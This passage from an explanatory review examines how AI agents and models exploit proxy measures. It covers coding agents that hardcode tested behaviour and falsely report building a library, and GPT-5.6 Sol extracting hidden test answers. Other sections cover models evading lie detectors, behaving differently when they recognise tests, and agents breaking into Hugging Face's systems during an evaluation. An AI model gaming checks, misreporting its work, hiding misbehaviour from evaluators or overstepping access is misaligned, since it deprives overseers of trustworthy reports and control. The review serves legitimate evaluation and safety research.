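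Zhao and colleagues argue that a positive gap reflects gaming, because the specification already requires every combination the hidden tests check. A program that met the specification would therefore pass both sets of tests. The gap shows that the program is faulty and its visible score is too high, but not that optimising the visible score caused the fault. They themselves say that the database agent wasn't deliberately reward hacking, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the faulty programs they inspected had features that didn't work together or mishandled unusual cases.

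In an experiment that helps separate the two explanations, they added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the hidden set unchanged. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could evidently make the features work together once the visible tests rewarded it. On several other tasks, the gap hardly moved, which suggests that the agents couldn't do the work. On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points. The added tests also made the visible set more like the hidden one, so a small gap afterwards is weaker evidence of a good program than before.

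The gap between visible and hidden scores can also mislead someone comparing programs. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, while a useful one that passes 95% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones has a gap of 25 points. The hidden score is a better measure of quality than the gap, and tracking it over time is a better way to detect exploitation. The C compiler's hidden score fell from 43% to zero while its visible score rose. Inability can't explain that fall, because the same run had already produced a better program.

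Another way to rule out inability is to give the same agents the same task with and without the tests. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) did this with two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents had to rebuild an interactive data table as a *library*, a set of components that other programs can reuse, and 222 tests checked the table's behaviour. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In twelve others, they could run the tests and see which ones failed, but couldn't read the test code.

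Agents without access to the tests built real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. Eleven of the twelve runs with access produced libraries that passed 221 or 222. The agent in the remaining run never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

The tests could check the table only inside a demonstration program that was meant to use the library. In seven of the twelve runs, the agent wrote some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration and left the corresponding part of the library unused or missing. In one run, the agent delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library but reported that it had implemented the components. The agents were capable of building these parts, since they built working versions in all six runs without the tests.

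By the definition used here, this is proxy exploitation, because the agent raised the score without supplying the reusable library that the user wanted. Ma and colleagues don't call it reward hacking, because the tests contain no errors and a correct library would pass them all. More tests of the table's behaviour wouldn't have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by reading the code, then confirmed it by disabling parts of the library and rerunning the tests. When they disabled one unused component, all 29 of its tests still passed. When they disabled the same component in a run that used it, 12 of the 29 failed. The study covers 18 runs of one task, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

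### Hidden tests that reject correct programs

A program can also fail hidden tests because the tests are wrong. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard benchmark for coding agents, consists of 500 real problems that users reported in open-source software. The hidden tests for each problem come from the change that originally fixed it. Developers wrote them to check that particular fix, so a different fix that works equally well can fail them.

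OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- **Too narrow (35.5%).** The tests insist on details that the problem description leaves open. In one case they import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a correct program that uses another name fails.
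- **Too wide (18.8%).** The tests check for things that nobody asked the agent to do. One original change fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.
- **Other faults (5.1%).**

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model often failed them, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even if every other problem were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty. Experts had already reviewed the benchmark to remove such problems.

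Strict tests can also favour a model that has memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. A high score on hidden tests may therefore partly reflect memorisation, even if the agent has no access to the tests while it works.

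OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated process with a final human judgement flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and a team of engineers flagged 34.1%. The audit found overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour, and tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. In 9.4% of all tasks, weak tests were the fault the engineers named most often.

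The best model had passed 80.3% of these public tasks and failed 19.7%. If at least 27.4% of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks it passed make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Weak tests would explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memory of the original fix could explain others.

These audits needed a great deal of expert time. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to find overly strict tests with less of it. Two language models read each task's description and tests, then judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. On tasks where the answer was already known, the pair flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. The 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of its flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

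Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks, and 61% of the 2,186 agent-written fixes that had failed now passed. Some of those fixes may be wrong, because looser tests can also accept incorrect programs. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed. The gap between the two rates still suggests that the original tests had rejected many correct programs. Tests that accept incorrect programs are also common. In earlier work that Aggarwal and Hu describe, stronger tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted, and changed the rank of all 30 leading entries.

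Overly strict hidden tests can make honest agents look exploitative. Suppose 10% of the programs that pass the visible tests are exploiting them, and the hidden tests catch every one. If 23% of tasks have overly strict hidden tests, and those tests reject half of correct programs, then another 10% of the programs will fail despite being correct (0.9 × 0.23 × 0.5), so about half of the failures would be false alarms. Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes some of this error, as long as neither is better at guessing or remembering the details that the tests require.

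Running a known correct program against the hidden tests is a basic safeguard, but it can't detect tests that accept only that program. In SWE-bench, for example, the original fixes pass their own tests, so running them wouldn't show whether the tests reject other correct fixes. Running several independently written correct programs would be a better check.

Agents could write the hidden tests themselves, which would make it easier to cover many combinations of features, but they aren't yet very good at it. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) gave agents the specifications of 165 applications and measured how many broken versions their tests caught, where each version deliberately violated one requirement. Even the best agents caught fewer than 60%. Their tests often lacked the relevant combinations of inputs, which SpecBench's hidden tests include. About 12% of the agents' tests failed on the reference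 program.

*SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested checks written by four agents on 291 tasks. The checks missed a violation of the specification on 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected a compliant program on 15% to 27%. One agent's checks caught violations on eight percentage points more of the tasks than another's, but also rejected compliant programs on eight points more. An evaluation that counted only the violations caught would have unjustifiably ranked the first agent higher.

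### Language-model judges of code

A judge that reads the program can detect things that a test can't, such as a stored list of answers. Gabor and colleagues tried seven language models as judges of the Codex and Claude Code programs, giving each model the problem and the finished code. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. GPT-5's only error was a false alarm over a legitimate program with an adjustable setting. On the same programs, the hidden tests raised three false alarms and missed three heuristic programs. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests add very little to a good judge.

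The comparison includes only 12 cases of reward hacking. GPT-5 missed two of them, both on a problem with a faulty test. That is a miss rate of 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 48%. The true rate could be higher, because people mainly reviewed programs that an automated method had flagged. They spot-checked some of the others, but a hack that every method missed would probably have counted as a legitimate program.

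Contest problems are also unusually easy to judge because the programs are short and the cheating is usually obvious. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger programs, and other studies support this. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a judge the task description, the record of the agent's actions and the result for 40 attempts at longer tasks. The judge was right 36.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65% of the reward hacking and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate attempts. *BenchShield* attributes this to the judge not having the scoring code, which it needed to tell whether the agent's actions could have affected the score.

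*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examined why judges miss hacks. They often dismissed a degenerate program as poor engineering, even when the researchers gave them more explicit instructions. They also tended to clear an agent when the user in the conversation had missed the hack and accepted the work. According to Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.2 detected 63% of the hacks in this dataset, which covers 54 types. It is hard to distinguish bad work from exploitation using either these judges or the SpecBench gap.

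A judge can also use the hidden tests as evidence. *Countdown-Code* (2026) states that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not enough to establish reward hacking. Its judge is given the program and both sets of tests, and checks for values copied from the visible tests or fixed answers that wouldn't work on other inputs. The paper counts a program as reward hacking only if it passes the visible tests, on the grounds that a program that fails them has gained nothing. Gabor and colleagues point out that this rule excludes failed attempts to cheat. Some of Claude Code's hardcoded programs failed even the visible tests because the agent had copied only a few of the answers.

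Hidden tests cost less to run than a judge, and persuasive comments in an agent's code can't change their results. Gabor and colleagues therefore suggest that large studies could run hidden tests first and send only the failures to a judge. This would work for hardcoded answers on problems with sound tests, but the three heuristic programs that passed both test sets would never have reached the judge.

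## Choosing and retraining on the held-out measure

Hidden tests give a fair estimate of how a program does on tests of that kind if the developer runs them once, on one finished program. A developer who runs them on 100 programs and releases the highest scorer, uses the results to decide what to try next, or adds the failures to the training data has started to optimise for the tests. The tests become less reliable as a check as more information about them reaches the optimisation.

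### Why the winner's score is too high

If 100 candidate models would each answer half of all possible questions correctly, and a team scores them on 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5/1,000)). The highest of 100 independent scores is on average 2.5 standard errors too high, so the top-scoring model looks about 4 points better than it is. On new questions it would average 50%. This overestimate is called *selection bias*, and the table gives its average size in percentage points.

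| Candidates | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

Choosing the top-scoring candidate can still be sound. If the candidates' true accuracies also varied, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the winner would score about 5.6 points above the average candidate, and half of that lead would come from higher true accuracy. The team should choose the winner, but score it on fresh questions before quoting a figure. The bias is smaller when the candidates make mostly the same mistakes. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.75, the 4-point bias would shrink to 2 points.

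Testing on fresh questions corrects only for luck. If the tests have a systematic flaw, choosing the highest score favours whichever candidate exploits it. In SpecBench, for example, the search kept a table of stored outputs instead of a real compiler.

### When each question depends on earlier answers

The table assumes that the team fixes its candidates in advance. Usually a team looks at the scores and then decides what to try next, which statisticians call *adaptive data analysis*. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the danger of this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using data that contained no pattern. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 variables with random values and a random label, and used half for training and half as held-out data. Their simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same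 sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation of chance variation from zero in each. The analyst then combined 500 of them into a simple classifier.

No classifier can predict a random label more than 50% of the time, but this one scored over 63% on both the training half and the held-out half. By chance, about 500 of the 10,000 variables pass the filter, and each has a correlation of about 0.015 with the label in the held-out half, which makes it almost useless alone. When the classifier adds up all 500, the total leans towards the held-out label by 7.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 22.4, which is enough to be right 63% of the time. A 13-point error is 26 standard errors with 10,000 held-out examples, so picking the best of any feasible number of ready-made classifiers would never produce it. The analyst produced it by testing each variable separately on the held-out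 data and adding up the ones that passed by chance.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the held-out data. The analyst submits a quantity calculated on the training data, such as a classifier's accuracy. If the held-out value is within a set margin of it, Thresholdout returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. In the experiment the margin was 0.04. Chance correlations in the two halves rarely differ by that much, so the analyst learned almost nothing about which variables had chance correlations in the held-out half, and no longer overfitted it.

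To answer m questions to within an error of τ, Thresholdout needs a number of held-out examples that grows roughly as

(log m / τ²) · √B,

where B is the number of times the analyst may overfit before the budget runs out. The first factor is about what m questions fixed in advance would need anyway. The price of adaptivity is therefore √B, and a team that expects to overfit ten times as often needs about three times as much data. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, so its success isn't covered by the guarantee.

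Machine-learning competitions have the same problem, because entrants see their score on a public leaderboard after each submission and adjust their next one. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that updates an entrant's score only when a submission beats that entrant's previous best, and then shows only a rounded score. They report that it withstood practical attacks and worked well on real submissions from the competition platform Kaggle. But an entrant can get more information by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if an entrant has M accounts, a number of examples roughly proportional to M/ε³ is enough to keep the error within ε. That number is ten times larger for an entrant with ten accounts than for an entrant with one.

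### How much reuse has distorted real benchmarks

Most researchers have reused benchmarks for years without such protections. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this reuse by building a new test set for CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small images, and matching the original as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing models fell by 4% to 10%.

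The newest models lost less accuracy than older ones, although their designers had had the longest to adapt to the old test. If reuse had caused the drop, they should have lost the most. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by the same team, extended the work to ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10. Each extra point of accuracy on the old tests corresponded to more than one extra point on the new ones. The team concluded that adaptation to the old tests was an unlikely cause of the drops, and that the new images were probably slightly harder. Years of reuse had therefore done little harm to comparisons between models, although the accuracy figures didn't carry over even to closely matched images.

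Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, review several proposed explanations for this. One is that when models make similar predictions, there are fewer chances for one to score best by luck, as in the example with correlated scores. Another is that tests with many answer categories are harder to overfit. They also cite a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little overfitting to the public leaderboard. But a 2025 study in their review found that overfitting was common when people tuned a model's settings on validation data (held-out data for comparing candidates during development). The effect was usually mild, but sometimes the tuned settings did worse than the defaults.

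### AI agents that search by validation score

AI agents now do some of this tuning, and a single run can try several hundred models. The agent can't see the final test, so it uses a validation score instead. *MARS* (2026), which describes one such agent, calls this score a "proxy objective".

Early results overstated how much these agents overfit. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which agents competed in past Kaggle competitions. Choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Selection bias inflated that gain, because the same test scores were used to choose the entries and to judge them.

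Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that unreliable validation was a bigger cause than overfitting. The agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, so a lucky split or a bug could make a poor model look excellent. In one case, faulty evaluation code produced perfect scores regardless of the data. The researchers fixed the split in advance, with 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final entry. They also ran the scoring themselves and showed the agents only the result.

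With this change, the agents' average percentile rank against the competition's entrants was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. Without it, the figures were 56.8 and 56.3, so the extra two days of search did not help. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then tried choosing the final entry with the data that had guided the search. If the agents had overfitted those data, this method should have done badly, but it did almost as well as choosing with the untouched 10%. They therefore attribute the earlier decline to noise in the evaluation, but warn that agents with more computing power might still overfit.

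Bertran and colleagues studied the same question on eight tasks, from image classification to reward modelling. Their agents, which used Claude Opus, saw only a validation score for each model they submitted. Scores on an untouched holdout set stayed close to the validation scores throughout.

The researchers then cut the feedback to a single bit, which told the agent whether the new model had beaten its previous best. The agents did as well as before on all eight tasks. The restriction also makes it possible to bound the error in the validation scores. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the validation data can influence the seventh improved model only through which submissions counted as improvements, and there are about 14 million possible patterns. A score on 5,000 examples is so unlikely to be far off that, with 95% confidence, even the highest-scoring of 14 million fixed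 models would be off by at most 4.7 points. For the first model, which was built without feedback from the validation data, the limit is 2.4 points.

To see what real overfitting would look like, Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. On some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added label noise to reward memorisation. The validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score at 38 of 102 checkpoints, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples.

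The researchers could detect this overfitting without the holdout set. They had a fresh agent rebuild each model from the training data and a summary of at most 128 tokens (word fragments), which is too short to hold the quirks of thousands of examples. They then compared the rebuilt model's validation score with the original's. The rebuilt model scored more than 5% lower at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

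A short description can still exploit a flaw in the measure, however. "End every answer with a warm goodbye" is only seven words long, and a fresh agent that followed it would earn just as many hearts from Meta's users. Both results therefore concern overfitting to a sample. Limited feedback and short descriptions keep a score accurate on new cases, but they can't make it a better measure of the target.

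### Discarding failures or training on the test

A team can also train a model until it passes a test. Matt MacDermott, who wrote the Alignment Forum post described earlier, argued in 2025 that this is much worse than discarding models that fail. In his example, 10% of runs produce an aligned AI and the test is right 90% of the time. If the team discards the AIs that fail, half of the remaining ones are aligned. Training on the test instead may leave the share near 10% if the test is easy to evade.

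Discarding a model that fails the held-out measure doesn't change the other models, so a pass is just as informative as before. Retraining the model to pass does change it, and if a small adjustment would let a misaligned model pass, training will probably find that adjustment before it finds a way to make the model aligned. MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. Someone who stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence will probably find one. Someone who puts up a poster offering a million pounds for the translation will get replies from people who looked it up.

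Discarding failures requires many extra runs. In the example, 18% of runs pass, so the team needs an average of 5.6 runs for each pass. Adding a second, independent test raises the aligned share to 90%, but it roughly doubles the number of runs needed to about 11, because only 9% of runs pass both tests.

MacDermott acknowledges that real developers use the scores of earlier attempts to choose the next training method, rather than drawing methods at random. They also usually look for the highest score instead of stopping at the first pass. A team that reads the failed transcripts and adds training examples to correct the failures is close to training on the test.

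A published reply on the same forum objects that the comparison leaves out a possible benefit of training. It uses Bayes' rule in the form

odds of aligned after a pass = [P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)] × odds of aligned before the test.

The ratio in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. In MacDermott's example it is 9 and the base odds are 1 to 9, so an AI that passes has even odds, or a 50% chance, of being aligned. Training on the test changes both the base odds and the likelihood ratio. If it raised the share of aligned runs from 10% to 60% but left the test unable to distinguish aligned from misaligned AIs, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1 and a passing AI would have a 60% chance of being aligned, which is still higher than the original 50%.

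Training on a test is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the base odds of alignment by a larger factor than it lowers the test's likelihood ratio. For MacDermott's test, training would have to raise the base rate of aligned AIs above 50%. For a test that aligned AIs pass only twice as often as misaligned ones, with a base rate of 1%, raising it above about 2% would be enough. Strong tests should usually be kept out of training, since less is lost by training on a weak one.

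Training can also make a test worse than useless. The reply gives the example of rewarding a model for confessing few mistakes. A mostly aligned model with small faults would admit them and fail, while a dishonest one would deny everything and pass.

With two tests, a team can train on one and hold out the other. The table assumes, as above, that training on a test raises the base rate to 60% and makes that test useless, and that the two tests' errors are independent.

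| Method | Aligned among those that pass | Runs per pass |
|---|---|---|
| One test, discard failures | 50% | 5.6 |
| Two tests, discard failures | 90% | 11 |
| Train on one test | 60% | 1 |
| Train on one, discard failures on the other | 93% | 1.7 |

The last row looks best, but it depends heavily on both assumptions. If every misaligned AI that learned to evade the training test also evaded the second test, the figure would drop from 93% to 57%, because the second test would then reject only aligned AIs. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends this division of tests and stresses the same risk. It gives the example of *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. If developers train a model against a fixed probe, they can probably fit a new probe afterwards and still learn something from it. But if they keep refitting the probe during training, the model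 may end up with internal activity that no similar probe can read.

An experiment by the research organisation FAR, described in the post, gives some evidence on whether training raises the base rate. The training data favoured lies that a detector had missed. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they became mostly honest and lied less than 25% of the time. A strong KL penalty or a different training method also kept the lying rate low. So training on a detector can produce either outcome that MacDermott and the reply describe, and a fairly small difference in the detector's quality can determine which.

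### Correlated runs and small budgets

MacDermott's calculation also assumes that each run has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, but runs at one company share staff, data and ideas. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company's general approach is sound, in which case 20% of its runs are aligned, and a 50% chance that it never works. The overall chance is still 10% per run, and if the first run passes the test, the chance that it is aligned is 50%, as before.

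But a team that keeps retraining until a model passes will eventually get a pass even if its approach never works. Its final model has only about a 35% chance of being aligned. If the first ten runs fail and the eleventh passes, the chance is 19%, because ten failures are strong evidence that the approach is unsound. A team should consider how many attempts failed when it interprets a pass.

Few companies could afford eleven full training runs. If the team in MacDermott's original example can afford only three, there is a 55% chance that no model will pass its single test, and a 75% chance that none will pass both if it uses two. The team would then have to release nothing or release a model that failed, and a model that fails the single test has only about a 1% chance of being aligned. The reply argues that with so few attempts, raising the base rate matters more than preserving the test.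 It also suggests using smaller trial runs to learn which training methods to abandon. That is probably good advice, but each trial gives the team information about the test, so the team's later choices are no longer independent of the test.

### Feeding new judgements back into the proxy

Reward-model developers often do something similar on purpose. Once a policy has moved away from the answers its reward model was trained on, they collect judgements of its new answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how well this works over four rounds. They used a larger reward model as the target, as in the OpenAI experiment. In each round, they used it to judge the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, then trained a small proxy on those judgements.

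In the first round, the target score collapsed at high KL divergence and became negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and target had narrowed. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and every variant tested still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth.

Pooling the judgements from all rounds worked best. It also gave the last proxy four times as much data as the first, so some of the improvement came from having more of it. But proxies that used only the latest 1,000 instructions did much better than the first-round proxy, so judgements of the policy's current answers must also have helped.

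Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable method. When rounds instead continued from the previous round's policy, an overoptimised policy rarely recovered, even with a better proxy. An accurate check may therefore detect overoptimisation too late to repair the policy.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used an expert's judgements both to update the proxy and to decide when to stop. They trained a small Qwen3 model to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert, giving each answer a written assessment and a score. Training directly on the expert's scores took around 100,000 judgements, and the researchers measured each method that used fewer by how much of the improvement from direct training it achieved.

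A proxy that never received expert feedback achieved 8% of the improvement for stories and 39% for experiment plans before the expert's score began to fall. One group of methods gave the proxy written marking criteria based on the expert's assessments. When the expert's score fell, the researchers collected new assessments, rewrote the criteria and continued. For stories, this achieved up to 35% of the improvement with about a fiftieth of the judgements, but almost all of the gain came from the first update. For experiment plans, it did no better than the unchanged proxy.

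Training the proxy on the expert's full assessments at regular intervals worked much better. For stories, it achieved about 80% of the improvement with a twentieth of the judgements, and all of it with a third. For experiment plans, a tenth was enough for the full improvement. A proxy trained only on the expert's scores, without the written reasons, led to overoptimisation within 200 steps after every update, even though each update restored its agreement with the expert.

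Agreement between the proxy and the expert wasn't a reliable warning sign either, because in some later rounds the expert's score fell while the proxy's scores still correlated positively with the expert's. Ye and Benton had to use some of the expert's judgements to check directly whether the policy was getting worse. With the written criteria, the expert's work was mostly checking for overoptimisation and choosing between proxies. For stories, each set of criteria drew on ten assessed answers, while choosing among 20 sets took 800. These results come from one or two runs of each method, with a language model in place of a human expert.

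### Why retraining calls for a fresh check

Ye and Benton also saved the judgements from their overoptimisation checks and reused them to improve the proxy. This makes good use of expensive data, but the proxy learns the expert's mistakes along with the expert's knowledge. These shared errors weaken the check, as the earlier arithmetic shows.

Suppose answer quality has a variance of 1, the proxy's error a variance of 1 and the expert's error a variance of 0.25, all independent. Among answers with a proxy score of 4, true quality falls short of that score by 2 points on average, and the expert's scores show the full shortfall. Now suppose that after retraining, the proxy's error equals the expert's error plus an independent error with a variance of 0.1. At the same proxy score, the true shortfall is 1.04 points, but the expert's scores show only 0.30. Retraining has therefore reduced the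 shortfall measured by the expert by 85%, although the true shortfall has fallen by only about half.

Asking the same expert to judge new answers wouldn't reveal the rest, because the expert would repeat the same mistakes. Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Ye and Benton could have observed this effect, because in each study the same model supplied the judgements and measured the final result. In Meta's case, retraining the heart predictor on the aggressive chatbot's conversations might have corrected some mistaken predictions, but the new predictor would still have rewarded farewells if users kept hearting them.

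A team that plans to retrain therefore needs a measure that it doesn't use in any round, and whose errors overlap as little as possible with those of the judges who supply the training labels. For Ye and Benton's experiment plans, the team could have researchers carry out some of them and see which produce useful results. That would be far too slow to guide training, but a final check needs only enough cases to compare a few models. If the chosen model fails and the team uses the failure to retrain it, the next version needs another check.

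## When the system can recognise or reach the check

A measure can give misleading results even if a team never uses it for training or selection. The model may classify a situation as a test and behave differently than it would with real users. It may also gain access to the answers or to the program that scores it.

### Behaving differently under test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. Such rates usually count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test, so they miss recognition the model doesn't write down. They also depend on the scenarios researchers choose. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of AI evaluation, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) say that claims about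 evaluation awareness need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures.

How much recognition distorts a test result depends on which cases the model recognises as tests. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real conversations but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a random 20.6% of the test conversations, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 4.0%, a fairly small error. If it recognises exactly the conversations that would have led it to misbehave, the measured rate is zero. This is a realistic worry because scenarios written to tempt a model into misbehaving can look contrived. A test can also overstate misbehaviour, if a model treats an artificial scenario as a game and does things it wouldn't do to real people.

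METR (2026), which measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It saw the model reason a good deal about the evaluation environment, but gave no rate comparable with the 20.6%. The model also cheated and concealed misbehaviour, often quite openly. METR found the openness reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A better result could therefore mean a better model or a less effective check, and METR thinks evaluators can't tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

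### When the answers are within reach

The same evaluation was meant to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

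METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

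| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

According to Transformer, 11.3 hours roughly matches the figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

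The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on the other five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluators exclude those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length would therefore be beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

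Each rule assumes something about how the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would always have failed, and counting it as success assumes the model would always have succeeded. Leaving the attempts out assumes the model would have done as well as it did elsewhere, which is doubtful if models cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Even 11.3 hours isn't a safe lower limit, because cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success under every rule.

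METR instead relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That seems reasonable, although cheating could have raised some of those scores too. It would be better to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks to see what the model does without them. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

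The consequences can extend beyond the score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Changing the form and scoring again

When a score may be unreliable, a team can test what it depends on by changing the answer and scoring it again, as Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) do in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. If turning an answer's bullet points into paragraphs removes its high score, the score came from the bullet points. The same idea applies to a simulated robot whose high reward disappears after a slight change to the simulator's physics.

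For each answer, a *stress test* makes five versions with a different format but the same content, and five that keep the format but paraphrase the content or extract its main points. The format changes keep the length within 5% of the original. The AI judge that gave the original score then scores all ten versions. If F is the average fall in score when the format changes and C the average fall when the content changes, the test statistic is

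G = F / (F + C),

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. Akter and colleagues flag an answer when G exceeds 0.6.

The paper gives two examples that the judge scored almost equally. A clear summary scored 8.1 out of 10 from the judge and 7.9 from people. Its F was 0.08 and its C was 0.15, so G is 0.35 and the summary passes the test. A repetitive answer full of headers and bullet points scored 8.2 from the judge but only 5.1 from people. Its F was 0.31 and its C was −0.12, because the judge scored the altered content slightly higher. G is then 1.63, which is well above the threshold but also outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1. The formula becomes unreliable when C is negative, and if F and C nearly cancel, G can take almost any value.

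The method also depends on the new versions meaning the same as the original. Akter and colleagues check this automatically by measuring how similar the texts are in meaning and whether each implies the other. About 94% of the format changes passed, and people judged 87% of a sample to be equivalent. When format changes failed the check, the false alarm rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%.

The paper reports a *precision* of 78.4% and a *recall* of 81.7% on 2,156 expert-labelled reinforcement learning episodes from games and simulations. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are exploitation, and recall is the share of exploitation that gets flagged. Experts found exploitation in 21.3% of the episodes, or about 460, so these rates imply roughly 375 detections, 85 misses and 100 false alarms.

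The paper's appendix, however, attributes these figures to six detectors used together. None of the detectors changes anything and scores it again, so the figures are not evidence for stress tests. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same two figures for a six-detector system. The two most important detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which is possible in a simulation but not when the target is impractical to measure.

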